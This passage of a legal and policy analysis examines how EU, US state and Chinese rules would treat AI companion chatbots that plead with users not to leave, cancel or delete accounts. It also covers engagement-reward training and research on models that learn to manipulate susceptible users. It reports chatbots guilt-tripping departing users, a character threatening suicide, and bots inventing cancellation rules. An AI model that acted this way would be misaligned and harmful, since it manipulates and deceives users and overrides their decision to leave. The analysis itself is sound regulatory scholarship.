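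The ban on repeated attempts could apply to all three exits. A user who types "goodnight" has decided to leave, and a character that answers three goodbyes in a row with reasons to stay is pressing her to change her mind. The same is true of a persona that keeps raising the subject after a user has confirmed that she wants to cancel her subscription or has asked to delete her account. A single "You're leaving already?" would not be covered, because it is not repeated. A company might also argue that the ban concerns choices such as declining a purchase or refusing data collection, not ending a chat, but Article 3(3) would make that argument harder to sustain.

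The other two entries are less useful against a plea. The ban on complicated refusals would apply to a character that makes a user justify herself before she can turn down a paid plan. The ban on fake notifications might apply to an app that announces a waiting message from a companion when there is none, but by then the user has ended the conversation and the company is trying to bring her back.

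Under Article 10(3), the Commission could add designs to this part of the list by delegated act, whereas only the EU legislature can change the UCPD's blacklist. If researchers showed that companion apps had found a new way to hold on to users, the Commission could respond without waiting for another law. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts a dispute over the limits of this power, because the EU treaties don't allow the legislature to delegate the essential elements of a law. Sibony and colleagues want the power to cover the entire blacklist. They point out that, despite its title, the DFA also governs offline practices, and the Commission could not update the rules on those in this way.

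### The plea as an addictive feature

Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) write in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the DFA and the EU KIDS Act, a separate proposal to protect children, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. In the DFA, the term appears in Article 17, which covers features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use. Domínguez de Olazábal lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and "certain AI interactions" among these features.

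The leaked draft is more specific about the AI interactions the Commission had in mind. 东方财富网's *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), a Chinese press report on the draft, describes them as interactions with AI systems that use simulated human relationships to keep people engaged for longer.

"Please don't leave, I need you!" matches that description almost exactly. Many other ways of prolonging a chat don't, such as an assistant ending every answer with an offer to draft another table, because they don't involve pretending to be the user's friend. The "one more thing" line from the farewell study is harder to classify. A companion delivers it, but it works partly through curiosity and doesn't require the user to have known the companion for long, so a company could argue that it doesn't use the relationship. Under the leaked wording, Article 17 could therefore cover the weaker tactics but miss the one that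 kept people chatting longest.

The same plea could fall under both articles, because Article 10 concerns the decision that the plea manipulates and Article 17 concerns the habit that it reinforces. A character that refuses just once to let a user delete her account is mainly a problem under Article 10, while one that pleads every night could be a problem under both.

Article 17 mainly requires companies to provide an off switch. Turning off autoplay stops the next video from starting, but it is less obvious what "off" means for a companion app, because the simulated relationship is what the customer came for. Hardly anyone who wanted a companion would use a switch that turned it into a plain assistant. A better switch would leave the character's name, memory and affection unchanged but prevent the app from using them to keep the user from leaving. The character would accept a goodbye, as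 Flourish's did in the farewell study, and would not message the user afterwards to bring them back.

Even a well-designed switch might not work every time, because a language model follows instructions only most of the time. Unlike autoplay, which can be turned off completely, a character told not to plead may still do so occasionally. An authority would have to decide how often that can happen before the feature no longer counts as "off". It could measure the rate by adapting the method of De Freitas and colleagues and sending a few hundred goodbyes with the switch in each position.

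The character might also object to the switch. If a user asks what the setting does, her companion could answer, "So you don't want me to miss you any more?" Article 29 seems to cover this. Sibony and colleagues summarise it as a ban on any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with the new chapter, and talking users out of a control that the law requires would undermine compliance.

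### Why the features would stay on by default

The Commission considered making companies turn attention-maximising features off by default for everyone. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, it rejected this option in its impact assessment, partly over concerns about disrupting business models and the consumer experience. Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible, presented the proposal as "more choice and control for consumers" (The Brussels Times, *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, 2026), and the option the Commission chose fits that description.

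The concern about consumer experience is reasonable for autoplay, which many people would be annoyed to lose. It is weak for emotional pleas, since users who want a clingy character could turn that behavior on. The concern about business models is weaker still, because a company that depends on users not finding a setting gives them little choice.

The proposal already takes the stricter approach in Article 14, which would require products that are aimed at minors, or that minors are known to use, to keep paid virtual currencies off for minors until a parent approves them. So the Commission accepts that a default can protect people better than an optional setting, at least when the users are children and the loss is money.

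Domínguez de Olazábal compares the off switch to cookie banners. Companies made the consent process for tracking hard to get through, people grew tired of it, and their frustration became an argument against privacy law. Before the proposal, EDRi (2026) had raised a more basic objection, that deceptive and addictive design shapes decisions "before people make a choice". If that is right, an off switch may not help someone who feels that her companion needs her, because she may never look for a setting that makes it seem less needy.

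Public opinion gives EDRi some support, though less than it first appears. In the Commission's 2025 consultation, 72% of respondents wanted new binding rules, according to Agence Europe's *European citizens want Commission to take stronger action to regulate addictive designs*. Domínguez de Olazábal adds that 58% of those who supported EU action on addictive design preferred to opt in to such features. Respondents chose to take part in the consultation, and the 58% covers only people who already wanted the EU to act, so neither figure measures what Europeans in general think.

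Some policy researchers wanted the DFA to go further and impose a duty of care on companies whose AI systems people use for emotional support. A company would have to anticipate and reduce harm whether or not the user had changed any settings. This would suit someone in a crisis, who is unlikely to go through the menus. But the duty would be vaguer than a requirement to provide an off switch, and a company might struggle to know when it had done enough.

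### Could the off switch become a defence?

Domínguez de Olazábal warns that an off switch "should never become a convenient defense for manipulation" and asks the legislature to clarify how Article 17 relates to the general bans. A company could argue that Article 17 deals specifically with AI relationships that prolong use and requires only that users can turn them off. It could then claim that a user who leaves the feature on has accepted the AI's pleas to stay.

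The argument that the off switch is a complete defence should fail for two reasons. First, Article 5(4)(c) makes a practice unfair if it breaches Article 17, but a practice that complies with Article 17 is not necessarily fair. Second, the Commission states in its memorandum that the DFA carries over the UCPD's rules while maintaining the level of consumer protection. Esposito and Ferreira argue that the UCPD already prohibits addictive design. If they are even partly right, accepting the defence would lower that level of protection.

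If a character threatens suicide when a user tries to leave, nobody would accept that a switch three menus down made this lawful. The same defence might succeed for ordinary pleas such as "I'll be lonely", because a court that already doubts they are manipulative could treat the unused switch as evidence that the user didn't mind. Parliament and the Council could prevent this by adding one sentence saying that compliance with Article 17 doesn't affect Article 10 or the rules on unfair practices.

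### The dispute over the word "addictive"

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank, rejects the category altogether. Patrick Grady, its head of European tech policy, argues that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that the Commission could cite no clinical evidence that the listed features cause addiction (ITIF, 2026). He adds that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could cover any engaging medium, from books to television, and predicts arbitrary enforcement.

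The objection to the definition is reasonable, because "excessive" needs a baseline, and two hours a day with an AI companion might be too much for one person and a comfort to another. The clinical objection is less persuasive. Consumer law doesn't usually require a diagnosis, and a countdown clock can mislead people who aren't ill.

Farewell messages avoid much of this dispute because the user sets the baseline. When she says she is going to bed, any time the persona adds by pressing her to stay is more than she had planned. The farewell study measured this timing without diagnosing anyone. A book, by contrast, does nothing to keep a reader who closes it. This argument doesn't cover everything in Article 17, though. Someone who scrolls or chats for hours without trying to stop gives no such signal, and for her the law would still need a workable definition of "excessive".

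Large companies opposed the DFA for a different reason. Apple, Google and TikTok told the Commission that existing EU law already addresses these harms, according to EPC's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. Domínguez de Olazábal writes that current law often does prohibit deceptive design, but that complex legal assessments have not stopped it from spreading. The companies' claim is mostly wrong for private companion apps when a user is ending a conversation, because the DSA's design ban doesn't apply to these apps and the UCPD's application is disputed.

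Academics at the DSA Observatory (2026) had also asked for more than an off switch, recommending in a May policy brief that the EU blacklist unacceptable addictive practices as well as deceptive ones. The Commission blacklisted ten deceptive designs but put addictive features in a separate article with a milder duty. Pleas to stay could fit either category, so companies would have good reason to call them engagement features rather than deception.

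### Subscriptions and accounts

In *Digital Fairness Act*, Stanciuc (2026) says the proposal would add an off switch for subscriptions as well as for addictive features. If customers could use the subscription switch at any time, people throughout the EU would have something like Germany's permanent cancellation button.

A cancellation button would not stop an AI character from urging the customer to stay. The company could defend a single appeal beside a working button as an ordinary retention offer. But if the character kept appealing after the customer had confirmed her choice, the ban on repeated attempts to reverse a decision would be the obvious rule to apply.

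A companion app might personalise its retention offers, offering a half-price subscription to users who seem ready to leave and no discount to those whose chats suggest that they can't bear to leave. Article 13 would ban personalised pricing based on profiling if it is reasonably likely to cause harm, but only when the company knows "with reasonable certainty" that the customer is a minor or vulnerable. The company would not have to process extra data to find out. This protects privacy, but a company that never assesses its users' vulnerability would run less legal risk than one that does so to help them.

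None of the new provisions deals specifically with closing an account, but Article 10 would apply to how a company designs the process. The ban would cover Character.AI's deletion pop-up, with its reminder of "the love that we shared", whether or not Character.AI is an online platform.

### Fines of up to 6%

The switch from a directive to a regulation is largely about enforcement. The Commission can enforce only provisions that apply directly, so it cannot itself enforce the 27 national versions of the UCPD. Under Article 30(4) of the DFA, it could investigate widespread infringements with an EU dimension, and under Article 35(6) it could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. When national authorities act together in cross-border cases, the maximum fine would have to be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned, or at least €2 million if turnover figures are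 unavailable.

The Commission's role in enforcing the Digital Fairness Act (DFA) depends on the accompanying regulation on cooperation between authorities, which Benton (2026) describes in *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices* as a separate enforcement reform. If Parliament and the Council adopted the DFA without that regulation, national authorities would have to do most of the enforcement of the new bans.

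A fine based on a percentage of turnover is also less of a deterrent to a small company. Character.AI took in about $5.3 million from subscriptions and advertising in August 2026. At that rate, 6% of a year's income would be about $3.8 million, less than Italy fined Replika's owner under data-protection law. For a company that size, an order to change how its characters say goodbye could matter more than the fine.

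Companies would have 12 months to comply after the DFA entered into force. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog considers this a short deadline for a law that would require companies to redesign interfaces across the whole consumer internet. Even if Parliament and the Council agreed on a text in 2027, the new rules would not apply before 2028.

### Children and the KIDS Act

To protect minors, the Commission has proposed a rule stricter than requiring an off switch. The EU KIDS Act, proposed on 17 September 2026, would require providers of AI companions accessible to minors to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). The same duty would apply to general conversational chatbots, so the provider of an assistant with a friendly persona could not avoid it by saying that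 the assistant isn't sold as a companion.

The duty falls on the provider from the start, so a 14-year-old would not have to find a setting or decide that her AI companion was too clingy. The effect would also depend on which apps minors can access. The DFA leaves age checks to the KIDS Act, and a company that couldn't reliably keep children out might have to remove dependency-building features for everyone.

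A plea to stay is a plausible example of such a feature, but a single plea is unlikely to create a dependency. Roeingh asks where engagement ends and dependency begins, and how a provider can test for harm that may emerge only over time. The farewell study could not resolve these questions, because its chats lasted 15 minutes and involved only adults. A provider would need to either follow young users for months or treat repeated pleas as a warning sign and remove them before anyone had proved the harm. Removing the pleas is cheaper and exposes fewer children to the risk, and children lose very little because they can return to the companion the next day.

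## Laws written for companion chatbots

Since 2025, several American states have passed laws specifically about companion chatbots. The first two, in New York and California, contain nothing about ending a conversation or closing an account. Washington, Oregon and Connecticut followed in 2026 with laws that restrict what a chatbot may say when a minor tries to end a conversation. Washington's and Connecticut's laws also cover closing an account. All three 2026 laws take effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has enforced them yet.

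### New York and California: reminders and crisis duties

New York's law has been in effect since November 2025. New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue on personal matters. The definition joins these features with "and", so a company could argue that an app with no memory between chats isn't a companion. It also excludes products designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help, so makers of general assistants could argue that the law doesn't apply to them.

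*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* (Public.Law) requires a companion chatbot to have a protocol for detecting signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm and referring the user to crisis services. *Section 1702* (New York State Senate, 2025) requires a notice that the user is not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction (but no more than once a day) and every three hours during a long one. New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, but users can't sue, according to Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

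An earlier bill, New York State Assembly's *A. 6767* (2025), would have required the notice to add that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion". That would have contradicted a character that says "I need you", which the enacted notice does not do. A user who says goodnight after 40 minutes will have seen the enacted notice only at the start of the chat.

California's first law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), defines companion chatbots more broadly. It covers any AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", whatever its maker designed it for. The exceptions include customer-service bots, video-game characters that can discuss only the game, and some smart speakers. A company must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would think it was human, and must have a crisis protocol. It must also remind users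 it knows are minors every three hours to take a break.

Californians injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. But the break reminder is the closest the law comes to addressing how users leave a conversation. It would not forbid a character from saying "Please don't go" to a 15-year-old who follows the reminder.

The July 2025 version of California's bill would have required companies to take reasonable steps against "engagement-maximizing strategies" that manipulate users emotionally, according to a legislative analysis (California Legislature, *SB 243*, 2025). The final law omitted this requirement, which would have covered manipulative goodbyes to adults as well as children. A court would have had to decide which strategies counted.

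### Three laws about saying goodbye

The office of Washington's governor, Bob Ferguson, partly modelled its bill on California's law, Government Technology reported, but the bill went further on exits from the start. Ferguson signed it on 24 March 2026 (Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*). Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) requires companies to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" and lists eight examples. The fourth is "simulating feelings of emotional distress, loneliness, guilt, or abandonment" when a user indicates that she wants to end a conversation, spend less time on the app or delete her account.

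This clause is much easier to apply to a farewell message than the general consumer laws are, because an authority doesn't have to show that staying in a chat was an economic decision or that an extra half-hour caused substantial injury. The clause describes simulating distress in response to a goodbye, which a chatbot does when it says "Please don't leave, I need you!"

The clause doesn't mention cancelling a subscription, but another item on the list covers requests for purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship". That item plausibly applies if a character tells a 16-year-old that they can stay together only if she keeps paying. It's less clear whether the law covers a character that merely sounds hurt when she cancels, although the word "including" before the list means that the eight examples aren't exhaustive.

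Connecticut enacted its law on 27 May 2026, according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill into Law* (2026). The clause on leaving in the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) is nearly identical to Washington's and names the same three situations. Oregon's shorter clause prohibits the chatbot from generating a message that "simulates emotional distress" when a minor indicates that she wants to end the conversation, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026).

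| | Washington HB 2225 | Oregon SB 1546 | Connecticut SB 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the company must treat a user as a minor | It knows her age, or the chatbot is directed to minors | It knows or has reason to believe she is a minor | It knows or has reason to believe she is a minor |
| What the company must show | Reasonable measures | That the chatbot does not generate such a message | Measures that meet or exceed industry standards |
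| Who can enforce the law | The attorney general, and people with a claim under the state's Consumer Protection Act | People who sue for damages, including a sum set by statute | The attorney general only |

The test for age could decide many cases. A 14-year-old who gives a false birth date but writes about her maths homework every evening gives the company reason to believe she is a child. That may be enough in Oregon and Connecticut, but in Washington the company could reply that it didn't actually know, unless the chatbot was directed to minors.

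Washington's law makes a violation an unfair or deceptive act under the state's Consumer Protection Act, which allows private suits only for injury to "business or property". A parent who paid for a plan might have such an injury, but a teenager who lost sleep probably doesn't. Unlike Oregon, Washington sets no minimum sum for each violation, according to LexBlog.

None of the three states' laws prohibits a chatbot from making the same plea to an adult. For adults, Washington's law requires a notice every three hours and a crisis protocol, and it prohibits the chatbot from claiming to be human. Mondaq's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Legislation* notes that Georgia, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have also passed laws on companion chatbots.

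### Lists, intentions and industry standards

The Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026), testimony from a libertarian think tank, complained that vague definitions would make compliance "a guessing game" and asked for objective, testable requirements tied to concrete product features. The complaint is fair for some items on Washington's list, such as "excessive praise", but weak for the clause on goodbyes, because anyone can send a chatbot 200 goodbyes and read the replies, as De Freitas and colleagues did. People will disagree about how to classify "You're leaving already?", but not about most of the replies that mention loneliness or need.

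A clause that covers only simulated distress misses other tactics. The line "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" kept people chatting longest in the farewell study, but it doesn't simulate distress. Washington and Connecticut might still cover it through a separate ban on statements "designed to discourage" breaks, if going to bed counts as a break. An authority would then have to show that the company designed the line to discourage breaks.

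Washington's legislature softened the ban before passing it. The bill as introduced, Washington State Legislature's *HB 2225*, required companies to prohibit manipulative techniques outright and listed only three, including the clause on goodbyes. The final law lists more techniques but requires only reasonable measures against them. This allows for a language model's occasional lapses, so one screenshot of a character pleading with a user to stay doesn't prove a violation. A pattern across hundreds of chats would be much better evidence that a company's measures weren't reasonable.

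One difference that favours companies in Connecticut's law is that the manipulative technique must be "intended to extend interaction". Washington's law defines the techniques by their effect, which is to cause the chatbot to engage in or prolong an emotional relationship. In Connecticut, as under the EU's AI Act, a company could argue that nobody intended a plea to stay that its model had picked up in training, and the attorney general would need internal records to rebut this.

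Connecticut's law measures a company's precautions against "industry standards" but doesn't define the term. Many companion apps manipulate users who try to say goodbye, so the industry's actual habits would be a poor benchmark. The law would protect children better if courts took "standards" to mean published good practice. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) avoids this problem by referring to honest market practice.

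A separate part of Connecticut's law, which also protects adults, could do more for people ending a subscription. Since 1 October 2026, a company may not renew an AI subscription, or charge for the renewal, unless it has given the customer written notice of the key terms and the customer has accepted them in writing. Read literally, this could require a new acceptance at every renewal, which would reverse the usual negative option by letting customers leave by doing nothing. Companies will presumably argue that one acceptance at sign-up covers later renewals, at least when they haven't added or changed any limits on the service. The text allows both readings, and only the attorney general can bring a case to settle the question.

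### California's second attempt

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill in 2025 but promised to build on SB 243, according to the California State Assembly. On 10 September 2026 he signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. OpenAI supported the bill, Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. The law's main duties start on 1 July 2027.

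CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text of Adam's Law, which requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging a child from taking breaks, suggesting that the child needs to return frequently, or claiming to be capable of emotion. The law has no clause about goodbyes, but a chatbot that says "I'll be so lonely without you" is arguably claiming to be capable of emotion. The rule on breaks doesn't depend on what a statement was designed to do, so it may cover the "one more thing" line more easily than Washington's law does.

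The law also limits the harm a chatbot can do by pleading with a child to stay. By default, a child can chat for no more than one hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these limits. A character that persuades a 13-year-old to stay after 50 minutes therefore gains at most ten more minutes. Push notifications are also off by default, which makes it harder for the chatbot to draw her back later. The daily limit equals the average time Character.AI's users of all ages spent on its app.

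The law may also protect some adults. A company must either determine users' ages by the methods the law prescribes or give everyone the protections meant for children. If an app did the latter, a 40-year-old user in California would be better protected than one in Washington from manipulation when saying goodbye.

The rules on closing an account are less helpful. Adam's Law defines a dark pattern as a "design choice" that substantially impairs autonomy or choice. That term could cover a character's replies more easily than "user interface", the term in California's privacy law. But Adam's Law bans dark patterns only in the design of the safety features and controls it requires. Another California law, AB 656, bans them in the account deletion process, but only on certain social media platforms (EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*).

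Adam's Law requires a company to keep a child's relevant conversations for at least three years if it knows that she has seriously harmed herself because of her chats, or if it has sent a parent a warning about an imminent risk. The company may not delete her account while it holds those records. The rule is evidently meant to preserve evidence for families and investigators, but a teenager who wants to be rid of the character may be unable to erase it. The company could still close the chat to her and keep the records where she doesn't have to see them.

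New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) is broader. It would bar companies from giving minors a companion that makes "emotional appeals" or suggests that it experiences human emotions, whether or not the user is trying to leave. This would cover almost every plea in the farewell study. The bill would also bar these companions from offering personal opinions, so one that told a 17-year-old it liked a film could expose the company to a $25,000 penalty.

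### China's draft duty to stop

In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft measures on human-like AI interaction services. Providers of emotional companionship would have to offer a convenient way to exit and could not obstruct users who chose to leave. When a user asked to exit, by a button, a keyword or similar means, the service would have to stop promptly. The draft covers users of every age. It would also bar providers from making addiction or the replacement of social contact a design goal, and would require a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use. The draft is not binding, but its exit rule offers an alternative to the American ones.

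A button is a simpler method than a keyword. When the user taps it, the app's ordinary software ends the session without a reply from the language model. With a keyword, the software has to check each message before passing it to the model. If the message is "exit", the app shows a fixed line such as "Chat ended" and generates nothing more until the user returns.

Keywords would often misclassify borderline messages. A short list would miss "my eyes are closing", while a long one would end the chat when someone typed "my boss told me to log off early". De Freitas and colleagues needed 60 phrases to search for goodbyes and presumably still missed some. A company could use a second model to detect when a user wants to leave and then show an "End chat" button, as long as the character stayed silent until the user answered. The company would also have to make clear that ending the chat doesn't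 cancel the subscription.

Such a rule would cover any reply that delays the exit, including "one more thing", so nobody would have to decide whether the reply expresses guilt, curiosity or affection. A strict version would also ban the friendly "Sleep well" that many users want. Allowing one fixed or neutral farewell would solve this without requiring anyone to judge emotional tactics.

### Is a plea to stay protected speech?

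Companies may challenge the new state laws under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. They could argue that a chatbot's replies convey ideas and feelings, as a character's lines in a novel or game do. The company that built the chatbot has speech rights even if software can't, and so do the users who want to read its replies. A law that bars a chatbot from expressing sadness when a user says goodbye restricts speech because of its content. Courts usually uphold such a law only if it is narrowly written to serve a compelling government interest.

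*Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) is probably the companies' best precedent. The Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, holding that games are protected speech and that the state had not shown that the games caused harm. A state defending a goodbye clause would also have to prove harm. The farewell study shows that pleas delay people's exit, but it tested only adults and measured the delay in seconds, without measuring harm to their health.

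The first important ruling on chatbots went provisionally against the industry. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the suit over the death of Sewell Setzer III, the company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case, partly on free-speech grounds. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She accepted that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but said she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. In her view, the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model counted as speech.

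Conway did not rule that chatbot output is unprotected, her decision doesn't bind other courts, and the case settled before any appeal. It was also a claim for damages over a death, not a challenge to a statute. States would be unwise to rely on her doubt, which seems hard to sustain as a general rule because people choose a companion's training, instructions and personality, and readers find meaning in its output.

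A safer reply to the free-speech objection is that the government may regulate commercial speech more freely and may ban it when it misleads. This works well when a character asks for money. "Keep your plan or you'll lose me" proposes a transaction, and it is also false if the company keeps the character available for free. The reply works less well when a character pleads with a user to keep chatting at bedtime, because the Supreme Court has held that a profit motive alone doesn't make speech commercial, since newspapers and film studios have one too. The free-speech objection is therefore stronger when a user is only ending a conversation than when she is ending a subscription. Other consumer laws also protect her least when she is only ending a conversation.

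States could also argue that they are protecting a listener who has asked to be left alone. In *Rowan v. Post Office Department* (1970), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let householders order a company to stop sending them mail. A user who says goodbye has made a similar request, at least if she repeats it. This argument supports a duty to stop, like the one in China's draft, better than it supports a ban on particular emotions, because the duty applies regardless of what the chatbot would have said. A state could adopt that duty without China's wider controls on speech.

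The required notices are easier to defend in court, because courts generally allow the government to make businesses disclose plain, uncontroversial facts, such as the fact that a chatbot isn't human.

### The federal push against state AI laws

Congress can override state laws, and in 2025 it considered stopping states from enforcing many of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a version of that plan from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed the executive order that led to the FTC's draft statement on AI accuracy. In the same order, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome.

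An executive order can't repeal a state statute. The administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress to override one. The order did not stop Washington, Oregon and Connecticut from passing their laws, or California from passing Adam's Law. It also called for officials to draft a federal law that would override state AI rules but leave child-safety laws alone.

That exception would protect most of the clauses on goodbyes, since they cover only minors. It might not protect Connecticut's rule on renewing AI subscriptions, which covers adults, or a future law against manipulative goodbyes to users of any age. A legislature that wants its law to survive has reason to limit it to children, both because of this exception and because courts tend to give states more room when they protect minors. Adults, including lonely people who have talked to the same character for years, then have to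 rely on general consumer law.

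## How a persona comes to argue against leaving, and who answers for it

A user who says goodnight and gets a plea to stay can't tell where the plea came from. The company may have told the model to keep people talking, or the character's description may say it is clingy. Training may have rewarded replies that led to longer or more frequent use. The model may also be imitating goodbyes in the novels and chat logs it learned from. Most of the evidence on these causes concerns ending a conversation.

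### Instructions, characters and imitation

The most direct way to make a persona argue against leaving is to instruct it to. Companies put hidden text, called a system prompt, ahead of each conversation, and one line telling the character to give departing users a reason to stay would be enough. No such line from a major companion app appears to be public. An authority that found one would need little further evidence of the company's motive. Fixed text on a screen is just as easy to attribute to the company. Character.AI's account-deletion pop-up, which Shen and colleagues reproduce, is part of the company's interface, so the company can't blame it on a character or an unintended effect of training.

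A character description works less directly. A description of a jealous girlfriend can produce a persona that objects when the user leaves, because a jealous girlfriend objects when her partner goes out. The writer may never have thought about goodbyes. If the company wrote the character or recommends it to users, the objection is a predictable result of the company's choice.

A persona could also learn to argue against leaving by imitation, without anyone choosing that behavior. Language models learn by predicting text, and lovers in fiction rarely part with a brief, casual goodbye. No experiment appears to have isolated this route, but general-purpose models behave somewhat like companions even without instructions to act as one. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) tested four such models, Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude-4, on 368 prompts. Replies that reinforced companionship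 were much more common than replies that kept a boundary. Later training for warmth could explain this result just as well as imitation.

### Chai's reward for keeping people talking

The clearest public account of training for engagement comes from Chai, one of the six apps in the farewell study. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a system built on GPT-J, which is tiny by today's standards.

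The researchers automatically labelled replies from real chats, giving a reply 1 if the user then sent at least K more messages and 0 if not. They tried several values of K, and 2 worked best. They then trained a second, smaller model to predict the label from the reply and the conversation before it. In the live app, the chatbot drafted four replies each time, and the user saw the one with the highest predicted score.

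They also tried another label, which scored a reply 1 if the user did not press the button for a different answer. In a 30-day test, they gave separate groups of new users a chatbot that used one label, the other, or both. The table compares each group with users whose chatbot had no scoring model.

| What the scoring model predicted | Change in average conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
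|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative gains. If 10 in 100 new users would otherwise have been active on day 30, about 13 would be with the best version. "Retention" here means coming back to the app, and the researchers did not measure cancelled subscriptions. The label that lengthened chats most did least to bring people back, so a company funded by advertising might well train for different things than one funded by flat subscriptions.

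Under the first label, a reply scores 0 if the character says "Sleep well" and the user goes to sleep, but 1 if it says "Wait, one more thing" and she writes back twice. Training on these scores would favor the second reply even if nobody at the company had considered how characters say goodbye. But Irvine and colleagues did not report what happened to goodbyes, and in the farewell study Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative replies among the five commercial apps. Either the effect was small or Chai had changed its methods by 2025.

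Chai can hardly call longer chats an accident, since it chose the signal and published the resulting increase. Whether it is also responsible for every tactic the signal might encourage is harder to settle and depends on what it could have foreseen.

### Later training experiments

Another reward signal taught a model to say goodbye rather than urge users to stay. Meta trained the model to earn "Love" reactions, the hearts that users can add to a reply, partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that the most aggressive version raised Love reactions by 28% in a live test. When pushed too far, the training produced a model that kept ending its replies with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", because users often give a heart as they close a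 conversation.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) reports that models trained on the approval of simulated users learned to identify and manipulate the susceptible ones, even when these were only 2% of the total, while behaving properly with everyone else. A company that checked a random sample of chats could easily miss this.

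Evidence from ordinary chat logs is consistent with Chai's label. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from the user or the chatbot, as after other messages. Such messages may not cause the longer conversations, since people in love talk more anyway. But a system that rewards long conversations would favour these messages either way.

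Large general assistants also learn from their users. OpenAI disclosed in May 2025 that it had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal before an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and that this may have contributed to the flattery. According to The Decoder's summary of a *New York Times* investigation, daily and weekly return rates had become the key measures of ChatGPT's success. Neither account mentions ChatGPT pleading with users to stay.

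### The company's words or the chatbot's?

A company might say that it never planned the plea and that the model came up with it. Air Canada made a similar argument in a small-claims case that a British Columbia tribunal decided in February 2024. Its website chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

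The Moffatt decision binds no other court, but its reasoning on attribution follows ordinary law. It would apply easily to a persona that tells a subscriber she can't cancel until the end of the month when she can. It helps much less with a persona that says "I'll be lonely", because Moffatt's claim depended on a false statement of fact that cost him money.

The EU's Court of Justice had already reached a similar result under the UCPD in *UPC Magyarország* (2015). A Hungarian cable company told a customer the wrong end date for the period he had paid for. He timed his cancellation by that date and ended up owing for extra weeks. The Court held that wrong information given to one customer can be a misleading practice, even if the company made an honest mistake. A company whose chatbot invents a cancellation rule would struggle to distinguish its case from this one.

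American deception law doesn't require intent either, and it has long held companies responsible for their sales staff. In *Standard Distributors v. FTC* (1954), a federal appeals court held a company responsible for its agents' false claims even though it had tried to stop them. No court appears to have applied that rule to a companion persona, though a company has far more control over a model than over a travelling salesman.

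The "unplanned" defence therefore fails where liability depends only on what the company told the customer. It still has force under laws where purpose matters, such as the EU's AI Act and Connecticut's chatbot law. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) argues that companies should be judged on whether they recognised and reduced a foreseeable tendency, rather than on intent. Neither of those laws uses that test, though it seems right as policy for a product whose maker can't predict any single sentence but can measure what the product tends to do.

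### When another user wrote the character

A possessive character on Character.AI threatened suicide when a user tried to break up with it. The company could say that a stranger wrote the character. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects websites from liability for content that other people provide. The character's description is such content, but the company's model generated the threat. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court refused the protection to a site that had helped develop the unlawful content. No appeals court appears to have decided how Section 230 applies to a chatbot's replies, but the company's position looks weak.

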